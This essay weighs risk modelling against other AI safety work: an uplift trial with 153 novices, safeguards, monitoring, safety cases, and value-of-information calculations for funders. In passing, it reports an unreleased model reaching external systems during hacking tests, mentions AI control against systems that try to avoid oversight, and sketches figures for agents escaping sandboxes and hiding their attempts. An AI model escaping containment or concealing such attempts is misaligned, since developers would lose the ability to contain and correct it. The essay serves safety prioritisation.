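Neither risk modelling nor risk assessment has its own entry, because the survey covered technical work on AI models and their immediate surroundings and left out governance. The closest entry, on cyber threats, ranked ninth and combines threat modelling with evaluation. Four people rated it, and if one of them had scored it a point higher or lower on both questions, it would have risen to second or fallen to joint 18th.

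The broad pattern looks firmer, since six of the top ten areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But different people rated different fields, so a group that gave generous ratings could have pushed all its areas up the list. Every area of research on interactions between several AI agents ranked in the top 30, which may be because the field is promising or because the few people who rated it were enthusiastic. The survey gives funders reason to take evaluations and monitoring seriously, but almost no information about whether risk modelling deserves more effort than they do.

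### What a trial with 153 novices measured

An uplift trial tests what people can do with an AI system, whereas most capability evaluations test the system on its own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that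 included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In a separate forecasting study, specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

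So few people finished that the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and on average succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

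The invented bioterrorism example from earlier shows the effect on a risk estimate most clearly. In it, one person a year wants to cause an epidemic, 1 in 20 of those able to make the virus would start one, and an epidemic kills a million people.

| Source of the success rates | Without AI | With AI | Change in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 12% | 27% | 7,500 more |
| Trial, people who finished | 6.6% | 5.2% | 700 fewer |
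| Trial, statistical model | 6.6% | 8.7% | 1,050 more |
| Trial, top of the model's range | 6.6% | 15.5% | 4,450 more |

The forecast increase is about seven times the statistical model's central estimate and well above the top of its range. Even the 6.6% baseline is uncertain, because it is based on five people. Asking more specialists might have narrowed the range of forecasts, but it would not have shown that the work was much harder for novices than specialists thought.

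The trial also showed why AI helped less than expected. The AI systems gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. An expert who has never watched a novice use AI in a laboratory may overestimate how much it helps, as the group without AI did.

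The trial doesn't measure how likely a real attack is. Participants were given a working laboratory and simplified versions of some tasks, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since AI systems have improved and users may get better at working with them.

Trials like this are also expensive. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and spent about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, their time alone would cost about $565,000, before staff and materials. SaferAI's 900 expert estimates cost $10,000. Nobody could run such a trial for every factor in every model, so a rough risk model helps decide which factors to test this way. Luca Righetti, whose bioterrorism calculations start from this kind of test result, was one of the trial's two senior authors.

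Evaluation as a whole is fairly crowded, with companies, government institutes and non-profits all doing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy gave $25m for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an automated summary of other sources, repeats a claim that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28m in technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Laboratory trials are much less common, and earlier hands-on studies either were short or involved ten people or fewer.

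### Safeguards and monitoring

A safeguard can reduce harm even if nobody knows how much harm there would have been. Suppose a filter costs $2m a year and prevents three quarters of the harm that an AI system adds. It is worth installing if the system would otherwise add more than about $2.7m in harm a year. A team that estimates the added harm at between $10m and $1bn a year already knows the filter is worth installing, and would do better to spend its time working on the filter than narrowing the estimate.

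A risk model matters more when the safeguard has serious drawbacks. A strict filter on malicious code also blocks people who defend networks professionally, so a developer has to weigh the attacks it stops against the defence work it hinders. Building scenarios can also keep a team from perfecting a filter for a step that attackers find easy anyway.

Most evidence about how much safeguards reduce real harm is opinion, such as the expert estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk study. A trial could test AI safeguards directly by adding a third group that uses the same AI systems with filters on. But with completion rates near 6%, the trial would need far more than 153 people to detect a difference.

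Survey respondents ranked monitoring of AI agents fourth, and it was among the areas on which they agreed most, but they ranked defences against jailbreaks (tricks that get an AI system to ignore its rules) 51st. Monitoring has since attracted a lot of funding, including the $70m grant to Redwood Research, which developed AI control, a set of methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to avoid oversight. A small extra grant for control research may therefore matter less now than it would have in early 2025, although a new problem could still absorb the people and money.

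### Alignment and interpretability

Alignment research has the advantage of addressing loss of control, where risk estimates are weakest. Someone trying to detect deception in an AI system doesn't need to know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 10%. A list of ways that control could fail would help researchers choose what to study, but they can write one without estimating how likely each failure is.

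However, modest sums may not achieve much. Respondents to the survey gave the highest possible importance score, 5.00, to understanding how language models reason, but only 3.50 for tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that such problems probably need larger, multi-year programmes. Analysis of a model's internal features and circuits ranked only 60th, and respondents disagreed more about it than about almost any other area.

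The earlier search counts for interpretability suggest that this part of the field already has many researchers. A newcomer with the right mathematical training could still contribute a great deal, because progress may depend on a few good ideas. But a funder can't easily predict who will have them, and success is about as hard to verify as a risk model's estimate of a catastrophe.

### Proofs and safety cases

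Some researchers hope to prove that certain failures can't happen, so that no one has to estimate how likely they are. They would design an AI system so that someone could check mathematically that it stays within stated limits. For example, if an AI system controls the water level in a tank, engineers might prove that it never lets the tank overflow as long as water flows in at no more than 100 litres a second.

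The proof gives no protection if a storm brings in 150 litres a second. Scenario building is still needed to decide which conditions to cover, which failures count as harm and whether the mathematical description matches the real tank. A proof can replace a probability if its assumptions hold, but they can be wrong, as they can in a risk model.

People can write such assumptions for a water tank, but nobody knows how to write them for everything a general-purpose AI system might do. Verifiable architectures ranked 45th in the survey and produced the sharpest disagreement of any area. Their scores had an average variance of 2.80, which means they typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The area with the most agreement had an average variance of 0.29. The middling rank of verifiable architectures therefore comes from averaging the scores of people who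 think the work very promising with those of people who think it hopeless. A funder could reasonably back it as a long shot, but the survey can't show how likely it is to succeed.

Safety cases are less demanding than proofs because they can combine test results, design features and past experience. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to other safety-critical industries. A regulator could follow the example of the submarine programme SUBSAFE by requiring inspectable evidence and refusing to accept a probability in its place.

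Such a requirement may become more likely as developers call for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules in the United States. Those rules would depend on what AI systems can do, so a regulator could apply them without first estimating harm.

A stricter rule would require a safety case before a large training run starts. The developer couldn't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the argument would have to rely on results from smaller systems, forecasts of new abilities and evidence that the training environment is secure. The rule would protect against accidents during training, which a safety case written just before release can't prevent. It would also create work for risk modellers, because a developer can't argue that it has contained a danger without describing how the danger could arise.

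### Security and resilience outside the laboratory

Defences in the wider world work whichever AI system an attacker uses, including one from a developer that ignores safety. Many also prevent attacks that don't involve AI. SaferAI's baseline for the harm from ransomware against small firms was $102m a year. If better backups and faster repairs cut the success rate of these attacks by a quarter, they would save about $26m a year even if AI added no harm, and about $51m if AI doubled it.

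A policymaker who distrusts AI risk estimates can therefore support this work with confidence. A risk model would mainly help decide how to divide the money, for example between hospitals and power companies, and records of past attacks can partly guide that decision.

Security around the AI models themselves is harder to improve with a small grant. Survey respondents scored access control and interface hardening, which help keep outsiders from copying a model, at 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, the largest gap in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes of more than $10m over two to five years, and suggest governments are best placed to pay for them.

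The survey didn't cover resilience outside the laboratory, such as screening DNA or protecting hospitals. Cybersecurity already has a large commercial industry, so a charitable grant adds little to total spending. Biosecurity has fewer paying customers and, judging by the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 7%, some donors who care about AI give biosecurity comparatively little.

### Are the alternatives less neglected?

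Jan and Charbel argue for risk modelling partly because they think company safety frameworks, evaluations and safeguards offer outsiders less opportunity. They are right that frameworks are no longer scarce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published by AI companies. OpenAI (2026) added a document in May that explains how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. But a published framework isn't necessarily a good one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI admitted its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them.

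The history of these frameworks also suggests that outsiders can influence them. METR, which is not an AI company, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company tried out the first such policy that September. Few outside proposals in AI safety have spread so fast. Improving twelve existing policies may be harder than proposing the first, but a company that is rewriting its policy can use advice immediately.

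The funding figures support Jan and Charbel's view that many people already work on evaluations and safeguards, but the figures don't show that the next project would achieve less. O'Brien and colleagues thought that evaluations of dangerous capabilities were still underfunded relative to their importance, and five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work named a lack of money for top researchers as the main obstacle. The laboratory trial shows that some kinds of study can be neglected even in a popular field.

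Comparing whole fields misses much of what a funder needs to know. Another multiple-choice test of biology knowledge may be worth less than the first careful scenario for an AI system escaping from its developer's computers. A second laboratory trial, large enough to measure the effect of current AI systems, may be worth more than a tenth model of cyberattacks. Jan and Charbel make a fair case that risk modelling has useful work left to do, but not that this work is generally better than what remains in other safety fields.

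### Knowledge of the danger or action on it

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external computer systems during internal tests of its hacking ability. eWeek reports that OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes (isolated environments for running software), network access and permissions. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards.

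People already knew about the general danger. Jan and Charbel had listed AI systems escaping from internal use among the risks that people had discussed for years but nobody had rigorously modelled. The experts surveyed in early 2025 had rated oversight and monitoring of agents among the most important areas. Nobody needs a probability estimate to see that an AI system taking a hacking test should not be able to reach other people's computers.

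*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates problems that lack a scientific answer from those where experts agree on the answer but organisations don't apply it. Keeping a hacking test away from outside systems seems to be largely the second kind of problem. More risk modelling would not have repaired a faulty sandbox, but an engineer with the time and authority to test it might have.

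A specific enough scenario could still have helped, because people can know that AI systems might escape and yet overlook one network connection in one test. To build an event tree for the test, a team would work out what happens if the sandbox fails, whether anyone is watching and how quickly they could stop the system. This might take a few days, and it would show whether everything depended on a single barrier. SaferAI's published cyber models couldn't have done this because they describe human criminals attacking companies rather than failures in a developer's own tests.

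Modellers can also use incidents to estimate how often failures happen. Suppose AI agents try to leave a sandbox in 3 of every 10,000 runs, and monitoring stops 9 in 10 attempts. A developer that does 100,000 runs a month should expect about three escapes in that time. It could replace these invented figures with measurements from its own logs and recalculate after each repair. It would also have to allow for a newer system that tries more often or hides its attempts better.

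### Competitors, suppliers and skills

Some of this work competes with risk modelling for money, and some of it provides the data that risk models need. Filters, sandbox repairs and hospital backup systems lower risk directly, so more precise estimates are worth funding only if they would achieve more than the same money spent on these measures. Uplift trials, capability evaluations and incident records both reduce risk themselves and make risk models more accurate. Moving money from them to risk modelling could therefore make risk estimates worse, even if it produced more models.

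The laboratory trial illustrates the danger. A modelling team that used the forecasts would have assumed a 27% success rate with AI, and consulting twice as many forecasters might have made it more confident in that number. With a fixed budget, the team might have learned more by building one model and contributing the rest of the money to the trial. But a rough model could also save money by showing that a skill hardly affects the total harm and so isn't worth a trial.

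Researchers are harder to move between fields than money. An interpretability researcher may know little about criminal gangs or epidemics, and an epidemiologist may be unable to build a monitor for AI agents. Of the survey respondents who gave their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning, computer science or engineering, and only 7% in policy or governance. Moving technical researchers into risk modelling would often replace good technical work with mediocre estimates. People who have modelled insurance losses or disease outbreaks might be much better recruits, and hiring them would take little away from technical AI research.

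Many contributors could keep their current jobs, because they can give their estimates part-time. If SaferAI's nine experts each worked half-time for a month, they would give up four and a half months of other work in total. The loss is much greater when a modelling team hires one of those experts permanently, particularly a security engineer whose employer can't find a replacement.

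## How to work out the share of effort

The value of a risk model is how much it improves someone's decision. Decision analysts call this the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the information minus the expected result of deciding without it. If a funder would make the same grant whatever the modellers found, the model has no value for that grant, even if it is accurate.

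### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a funder can afford one of two safety programmes. One guards against pathway A, in which criminals use AI for cyberattacks, and the other against pathway B, in which an AI system escapes its developer's control. The funder thinks there is a 0.6 chance that A is the main danger and a 0.4 chance that B is. The programme that guards against the main danger prevents 30 units of harm, while the other prevents 5. The figures are invented, and a unit could stand for a thousand deaths or a billion dollars.

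Without a model, the funder can expect:

- Programme A: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20
- Programme B: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15

It should choose A and expect to remove 20 units. If it knew the main danger for certain, it would always pick the matching programme and remove 30. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth at most 30 − 20 = 10 units, so no risk model can be worth more.

Real models are sometimes wrong. If the modellers identify the main danger correctly 75% of the time, whichever pathway it is, a funder who follows them can expect:

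0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 23.75

The model adds 3.75 units. If the modellers are right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20, and the model adds nothing. The funder was already going to be right 60% of the time by choosing A. A model has to beat what people know without it, so it has less to offer a funder who starts out fairly sure:

| Chance that A is the main danger | Harm removed without a model | Most that perfect knowledge could add | Gain from a model that is right 75% of the time |
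|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 23.75 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

The gain also shrinks when the wrong programme works nearly as well as the right one. If the wrong programme removed 25 units instead of 5, choosing A without a model would remove 28, and perfect knowledge could add only 2.

### Cost and uptake

So far the model has been free, and the funder has always followed it. Suppose instead that modelling takes 10% of the budget and that results fall in proportion to spending, so either programme achieves 90% of what it would have done. Call the chance that the funder acts on the findings *u*. If it doesn't act on them, it chooses A as before. Modelling pays if:

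0.9 × (20 + 3.75*u*) > 20

Dividing both sides by 0.9 gives 20 + 3.75*u* > 22.22, so *u* must exceed 2.22 ÷ 3.75, or about 0.59. If the funder is as likely to ignore the model as to use it, *u* is only 0.5, and the modelling is not worth its share of the effort even though the model is right three times in four.

Results may fall more slowly than spending, because the last projects in a programme are often the least useful. If results are proportional to the square root of spending, a 10% cut leaves √0.9, or about 95%, of them. The condition becomes 0.949 × (20 + 3.75*u*) > 20, so *u* only has to exceed about 0.29. A funder should therefore ask what the last 10% of the programme's budget would have bought. Where modellers have no arrangement with the person making the decision, *u* may not reach even 0.29, since developers' recent release decisions don't seem to have depended on estimates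 of expected harm.

The same arithmetic can suggest how much to spend. Suppose more work makes the model more accurate, but by less each time. With results again proportional to spending, and a funder who always acts on the findings:

| Share of budget spent on modelling | How often the model is right | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2% | 70% | 0.98 × 22.5 = 22.1 |
| 5% | 74% | 0.95 × 23.5 = 22.3 |
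| 10% | 75% | 0.9 × 23.75 = 21.4 |
| 20% | 76% | 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 |

The first 2% brings nearly all the benefit, and 5% gives the best result of these shares. At 10%, modelling still beats no modelling, but the result is almost one unit lower than at 5%. At 20%, the funder would have done better without a model.

### Overtrust

A poor model can do damage if people believe it. If the modellers are right only 55% of the time and the funder follows them anyway, the result is:

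0.55 × 30 + 0.45 × 5 = 18.75

The result with the model is 18.75 units, 1.25 less than with no model, before subtracting the model's share of the budget. If that share is 10%, the result falls to 0.9 × 18.75 = 16.9 units.

The model would cause this loss only if the funder trusted it too much. Suppose the modellers name B as the main danger. They would do so correctly in 0.4 × 0.55 = 22% of all cases and wrongly in 0.6 × 0.45 = 27%. A would still be the more likely danger, so a funder who knew how weak the model was should stay with A, and the model would be useless to them.

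In practice, the funder may not know how good its model is. Suppose the model is equally likely to be right 75% of the time or 55% of the time. Following it would remove (23.75 + 18.75) ÷ 2 = 21.25 units if it were free, but only 19.1 after the 10% cost. The model would be worth its cost only if the funder were at least 69% confident that it was the better kind, because 0.9 × (18.75 + 5 × 0.69) is about 20, the break-even point. Independent review is therefore valuable even if it doesn't improve any estimates, since it can help the funder decide whether to use the model.

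### What the case leaves out

The two-programme case leaves out some things that would make modelling more valuable, such as influence on regulation. Suppose a regulator directs ten times as much spending as the funder, faces the same choice, and has a 1 in 10 chance of acting on the model. The expected gain is 10 × 0.1 × 3.75 = 3.75 units, as much as the funder could gain by using the model. A regulator that trusted a bad model would multiply the losses in the same way.

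Reusing a model also makes modelling more worthwhile. If the funder faces the same choice twice and uses one model for both, modelling costs 5% of the budget each time, and the break-even chance of acting on it falls from 0.59 to 0.28. This requires the model to stay accurate until the second decision, which is difficult in a field where a new AI system can overturn an estimate within months.

Delay reduces the value of modelling. If the harm would accumulate evenly over ten years and the funder waits one year for the model, the programme prevents a tenth less harm. Combined with the 10% cost, that leaves 0.9 × 0.9 × 23.75 = 19.2 units, less than the funder would get by starting programme A at once.

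Real funders also have more than two options, and one of them is to back both programmes. This makes no difference when results are proportional to spending, because the money should all go to the better programme. But it matters a great deal under the square-root rule that made modelling look attractive. If the funder gives 64% of the budget to A and 36% to B, it gets √0.64 = 80% of A's full effect and √0.36 = 60% of B's. If the effects add up, the total is:

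0.8 × 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 25

The funder now expects to remove more harm without a model than it would by following a free model and backing a single programme. A model can still improve the split. When the full programmes are worth *x* and *y* units, the best split removes √(*x*² + *y*²), so the funder can work out what each finding from the 75% model would be worth:

| Modellers' finding | How often | All money on A | All money on B | Best split |
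|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| A is the main danger | 55% | 25.5 | 9.5 | 27.2 |
| B is the main danger | 45% | 13.3 | 21.7 | 25.4 |

The average with the model is 0.55 × 27.2 + 0.45 × 25.4 = 26.4, a gain of 1.4 instead of 3.75. After the 10% cost, the model is worthwhile only if the chance that the funder acts on it exceeds about 0.97, compared with 0.29 when the funder had to pick one programme. So before commissioning a model to find the best programme, a funder should check whether it can divide the money between programmes.

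### Barrett's method for valuing research

The worked case measures everything in units of harm. A funder comparing research with safeguards usually has costs in dollars and benefits in lives or probabilities, and converting one into the other is especially awkward for global catastrophes. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published figures for the value of preventing such a catastrophe range from $10bn to infinity. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

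Barrett avoids the conversion by comparing options on cost-effectiveness, meaning how far each reduces the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth paying for until its cost makes the best option after the research no more cost-effective than the best option before it. In simplified form:

value of research = cost of best option before × (risk reduction after ÷ risk reduction before) − cost of best option after

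If each programme in the worked case costs $100m, the 75% model is worth up to $100m × (23.75 ÷ 20) − $100m = $18.75m. At that price, the funder would spend $118.75m to remove 23.75 units, which is the same $5m per unit as without the model. Perfect knowledge would be worth $50m. Barrett assumes that the funder can pay for the model on top of the programme. A funder with a fixed $100m would have to pay for it from the programme's budget, and could spend at most $15.8m on the 75% model before doing worse than with no model.

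Barrett illustrates the method by comparing two ways of reducing the risk of catastrophe. One is to track and redirect asteroids, at $250m a year for 30 years. The other is to stockpile a year's food for seven billion people, at $0.70 per person per day, or about $1.8 trillion. Tracking only works against visible asteroids, whereas food stockpiles would also help after a nuclear war or the impact of a dark comet that telescopes had missed. Barrett assumes that the yearly probability of a catastrophic nuclear war is between zero and 1 in 1,000, and that stockpiles might cut the risk by 10% to 90%. A simulation draws values from these ranges 10,000 times and records which option is more cost-effective each time.

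| | Nuclear war included | Nuclear war left out |
|---|---|---|
| More cost-effective on average | Food stockpiles | Asteroid tracking |
| Chance that it really is the better of the two | 0.8 | 0.999 |
| Value of perfect information | $2bn | $400m |
| That value as a share of the option's cost | 0.1% | 5% |

Including another danger in the model changes the answer from tracking asteroids to building stockpiles. Modelling asteroids alone would not have shown this, however precise the model. An AI funder who modelled only cybercrime could similarly undervalue network security, which would also help against an AI system trying to escape.

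The dollar values need more caution. When nuclear war is left out, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that stockpiles are the better option, yet the formula still values research at $400m. On the usual definition, information that almost never changes the choice is worth almost nothing. Barrett accepts that the formula can give a positive value even when the best option stays the same. This may be partly because the derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and the two generally differ. For example, if a programme's projects are equally likely to cost $1m each or $3m each, $6m buys four projects on average, but dividing $6m by the average cost gives three.

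The method also leaves out the cost of the research, budget limits and the timing of decisions, and it treats an event as either a global catastrophe or not. Barrett's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these details, is to start with rough upper and lower limits for many risks and many ways to reduce them, and to add detail only where the value of information is highest. This fits the earlier table, in which the first 2% of the budget brought most of the benefit.

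### Whether decisions need the numbers

The value of a risk model depends on whether people need its probabilities to make decisions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) argue in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that they often do, because setting priorities and weighing one risk against another both require numbers, for example when a technology reduces one danger but increases another.

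They reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated ten methods of producing such claims. Every source on AI relied at least partly on someone's opinion. The ratings for the methods most relevant to AI were:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
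| Opinion survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more, but acknowledged that the results can be bad. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also warned that a model that is unfaithful or not detailed enough could mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence, which is the overtrust problem in the worked case.

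Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published a reply the same year. In his summary, the institute's *View the paper “Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe”*, he notes that, in the ratings, the methods that give better results are harder to use. Baum argues that the numbers matter only when they affect decisions. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the numbers than in what they can learn from the analysis.

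Baum (2019), in *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, had already distinguished decisions that need formal analysis from those that don't. People don't need a decision analysis to turn off the light when leaving a room, because it saves money, slightly reduces the risk from global warming and takes almost no effort. Nuclear disarmament is harder to judge, since it might make a major war less severe but more likely. Restricting advanced AI could likewise prevent a catastrophe but also deprive people of the technology's benefits, perhaps including protection from other catastrophes. Baum thinks such trade-offs can require numbers, as can decisions about dividing scarce money and attention.

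The two sides therefore hold fairly similar views. Baum wrote in a newsletter that many decisions could depend on how people quantify these risks. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that more rigour generally means less ease of use, but thought researchers could easily improve both. They also stressed that whether a claim is suitable depends on its context.

Baum's test is the better starting point, because it can show that a model is unnecessary before anyone pays for it. If the funder in the worked case could afford both programmes in full, it wouldn't need to know which danger was greater. If it can afford only one, Beard and colleagues are right that it has to judge how large the dangers are, but a rough judgement may be enough. With the original payoffs, A is the better choice whenever its chance of being the main danger is above 0.5, so refining an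 estimate of 0.6 to 0.63 wouldn't change the decision. But if programme B would remove 60 units when B was the main danger, the funder should choose B even if the chance of that were only 0.4, since B would remove an expected 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 5 = 27 units. The funder therefore needs to know the rough size of the payoffs as well as which danger is more likely.

### Four people with different budgets

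No single well-funded organisation has the job of reducing global risks as cheaply as possible. Barrett lists government agencies, charities, companies and individual researchers, each with a limited budget and other aims. A model that is valuable to one of them can be worthless to another.

Modelling is worth more to a funder that chooses its own grants, because the funder controls whether anyone acts on the findings. If the chance that someone acts on them is 0.9, spending 10% of the budget on modelling gives 0.9 × (20 + 0.9 × 3.75) = 21.0 units in the proportional case. If the funder has to persuade another organisation, and the chance is 0.2, the result is 18.7 units. In that case, the funder should get a commitment from that organisation first, or put the money into the programme.

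Funders should also beware of favouring whatever is easiest to count. In *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview from about 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed how to divide money between technical and strategic work on AI safety. His colleague Max Dalton had built a mathematical model of how money and people turn into progress. The model suited technical projects best, because their results are easier to track. A funder who valued risk modelling at zero because nobody could measure its effect would make the opposite error to one who trusted its totals.

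For a regulator, modelling may cost very little compared with the safeguards that companies have to build. If it costs 1% as much and comes out of the same total, the break-even condition is 0.99 × (20 + 3.75*u*) > 20, so *u*, the chance of acting on the findings, needs to exceed only about 0.05. A regulator can therefore justify a model that seldom changes a rule. But it should spend more of the money on independent review, since a mistaken rule would affect every company.

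A developer makes similar decisions at each release, so it can reuse a risk model, and it has private data that outsiders lack. Its main constraint is often time. If a release decision is six weeks away, expert estimates that take eight weeks will arrive too late. The developer would do better to spend a few days tracing how its safeguards could fail, and to build any numerical model between releases. It doesn't need a model to choose between two safeguards if it can easily install both.

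Suppose a researcher could spend three months either on a modelling project that would improve a funder's choice by 3.75 units if the funder acted on it, or on building a filter that removes 1.5 units. The modelling project is the better use of the time only if the chance that the funder acts on it exceeds 1.5 ÷ 3.75 = 0.4. The researcher can often estimate that chance by asking the funder what it would do differently after each possible result. Baum points out that commissioned analyses have a clear route to influencing a decision, while analysts of global catastrophes often start work because they care about the subject, without an audience waiting for the results. He recommends studying the decision-makers and looking for ways to reduce risk that suit their existing aims.

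### Three kinds of risk

Modellers have the best chance of showing that they can improve on an existing guess when they model cyber risk, because attacks happen often enough to test forecasts. A funder can reasonably pay for numerical estimates here, but should ask what a tenth model would change that the first nine couldn't.

Some cyber decisions also don't need a full risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose typical attacks. They asked experts which steps take at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take. A developer could use the results to decide which step to make harder without estimating how much money all attackers would steal in a year.

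In biology, the potential harm is so large that a precise estimate may not affect the first decision. If an epidemic could kill a million people, a developer might block detailed help with making viruses regardless of whether AI raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points or 10. A more precise figure wouldn't help with that decision, but it could matter for a more disruptive one, such as whether to restrict an entire AI system to vetted laboratories. For decisions of that kind, a laboratory trial may be more useful than further estimates, because forecasts of novices' success have been far from the actual results.

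A funder is least able to tell a 75% model from a 55% one when the risk is loss of control. If the two are equally likely, the earlier calculation gives 19.1 units when modelling takes 10% of the budget, less than the 20 from having no model. A scenario exercise that was no more accurate but took only 2% would give 0.98 × 21.25 = 20.8. This favours small exercises that list ways control could fail, and spreading money across several kinds of protection. Cotton-Barratt's reason for working on nearer scenarios also applies, which is that people can better assess what those scenarios will look like, whereas detailed work on distant ones may turn out to concern the wrong kind of system.

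### A checklist

Before starting or extending a risk model:

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the date.
2. Write down what that person would choose today and which findings would change the choice. If there are none, don't build the model for this decision.
3. Work out the most that perfect knowledge could add, and turn down any project that costs more.
4. Look for evidence that the model would be right more often than the present guess.
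5. Multiply the expected gain by the chance that someone acts on it, then allow for the cost and the delay.
6. Check whether the same money would achieve more in a trial, in better incident records or in a safeguard.
7. Build the roughest version that could change the choice, and repeat these steps before adding detail.

Modelling should stop or shrink when:

- every plausible result leads to the same choice, or the organisation can afford all the options;
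- the decision has passed, or the person making it can't say what would change their mind;
- a test could settle the main uncertainty for less than another round of expert estimates;
- swapping one expert or assumption moves the answer more than months of added detail;
- people have begun to follow the total without asking what it rests on.
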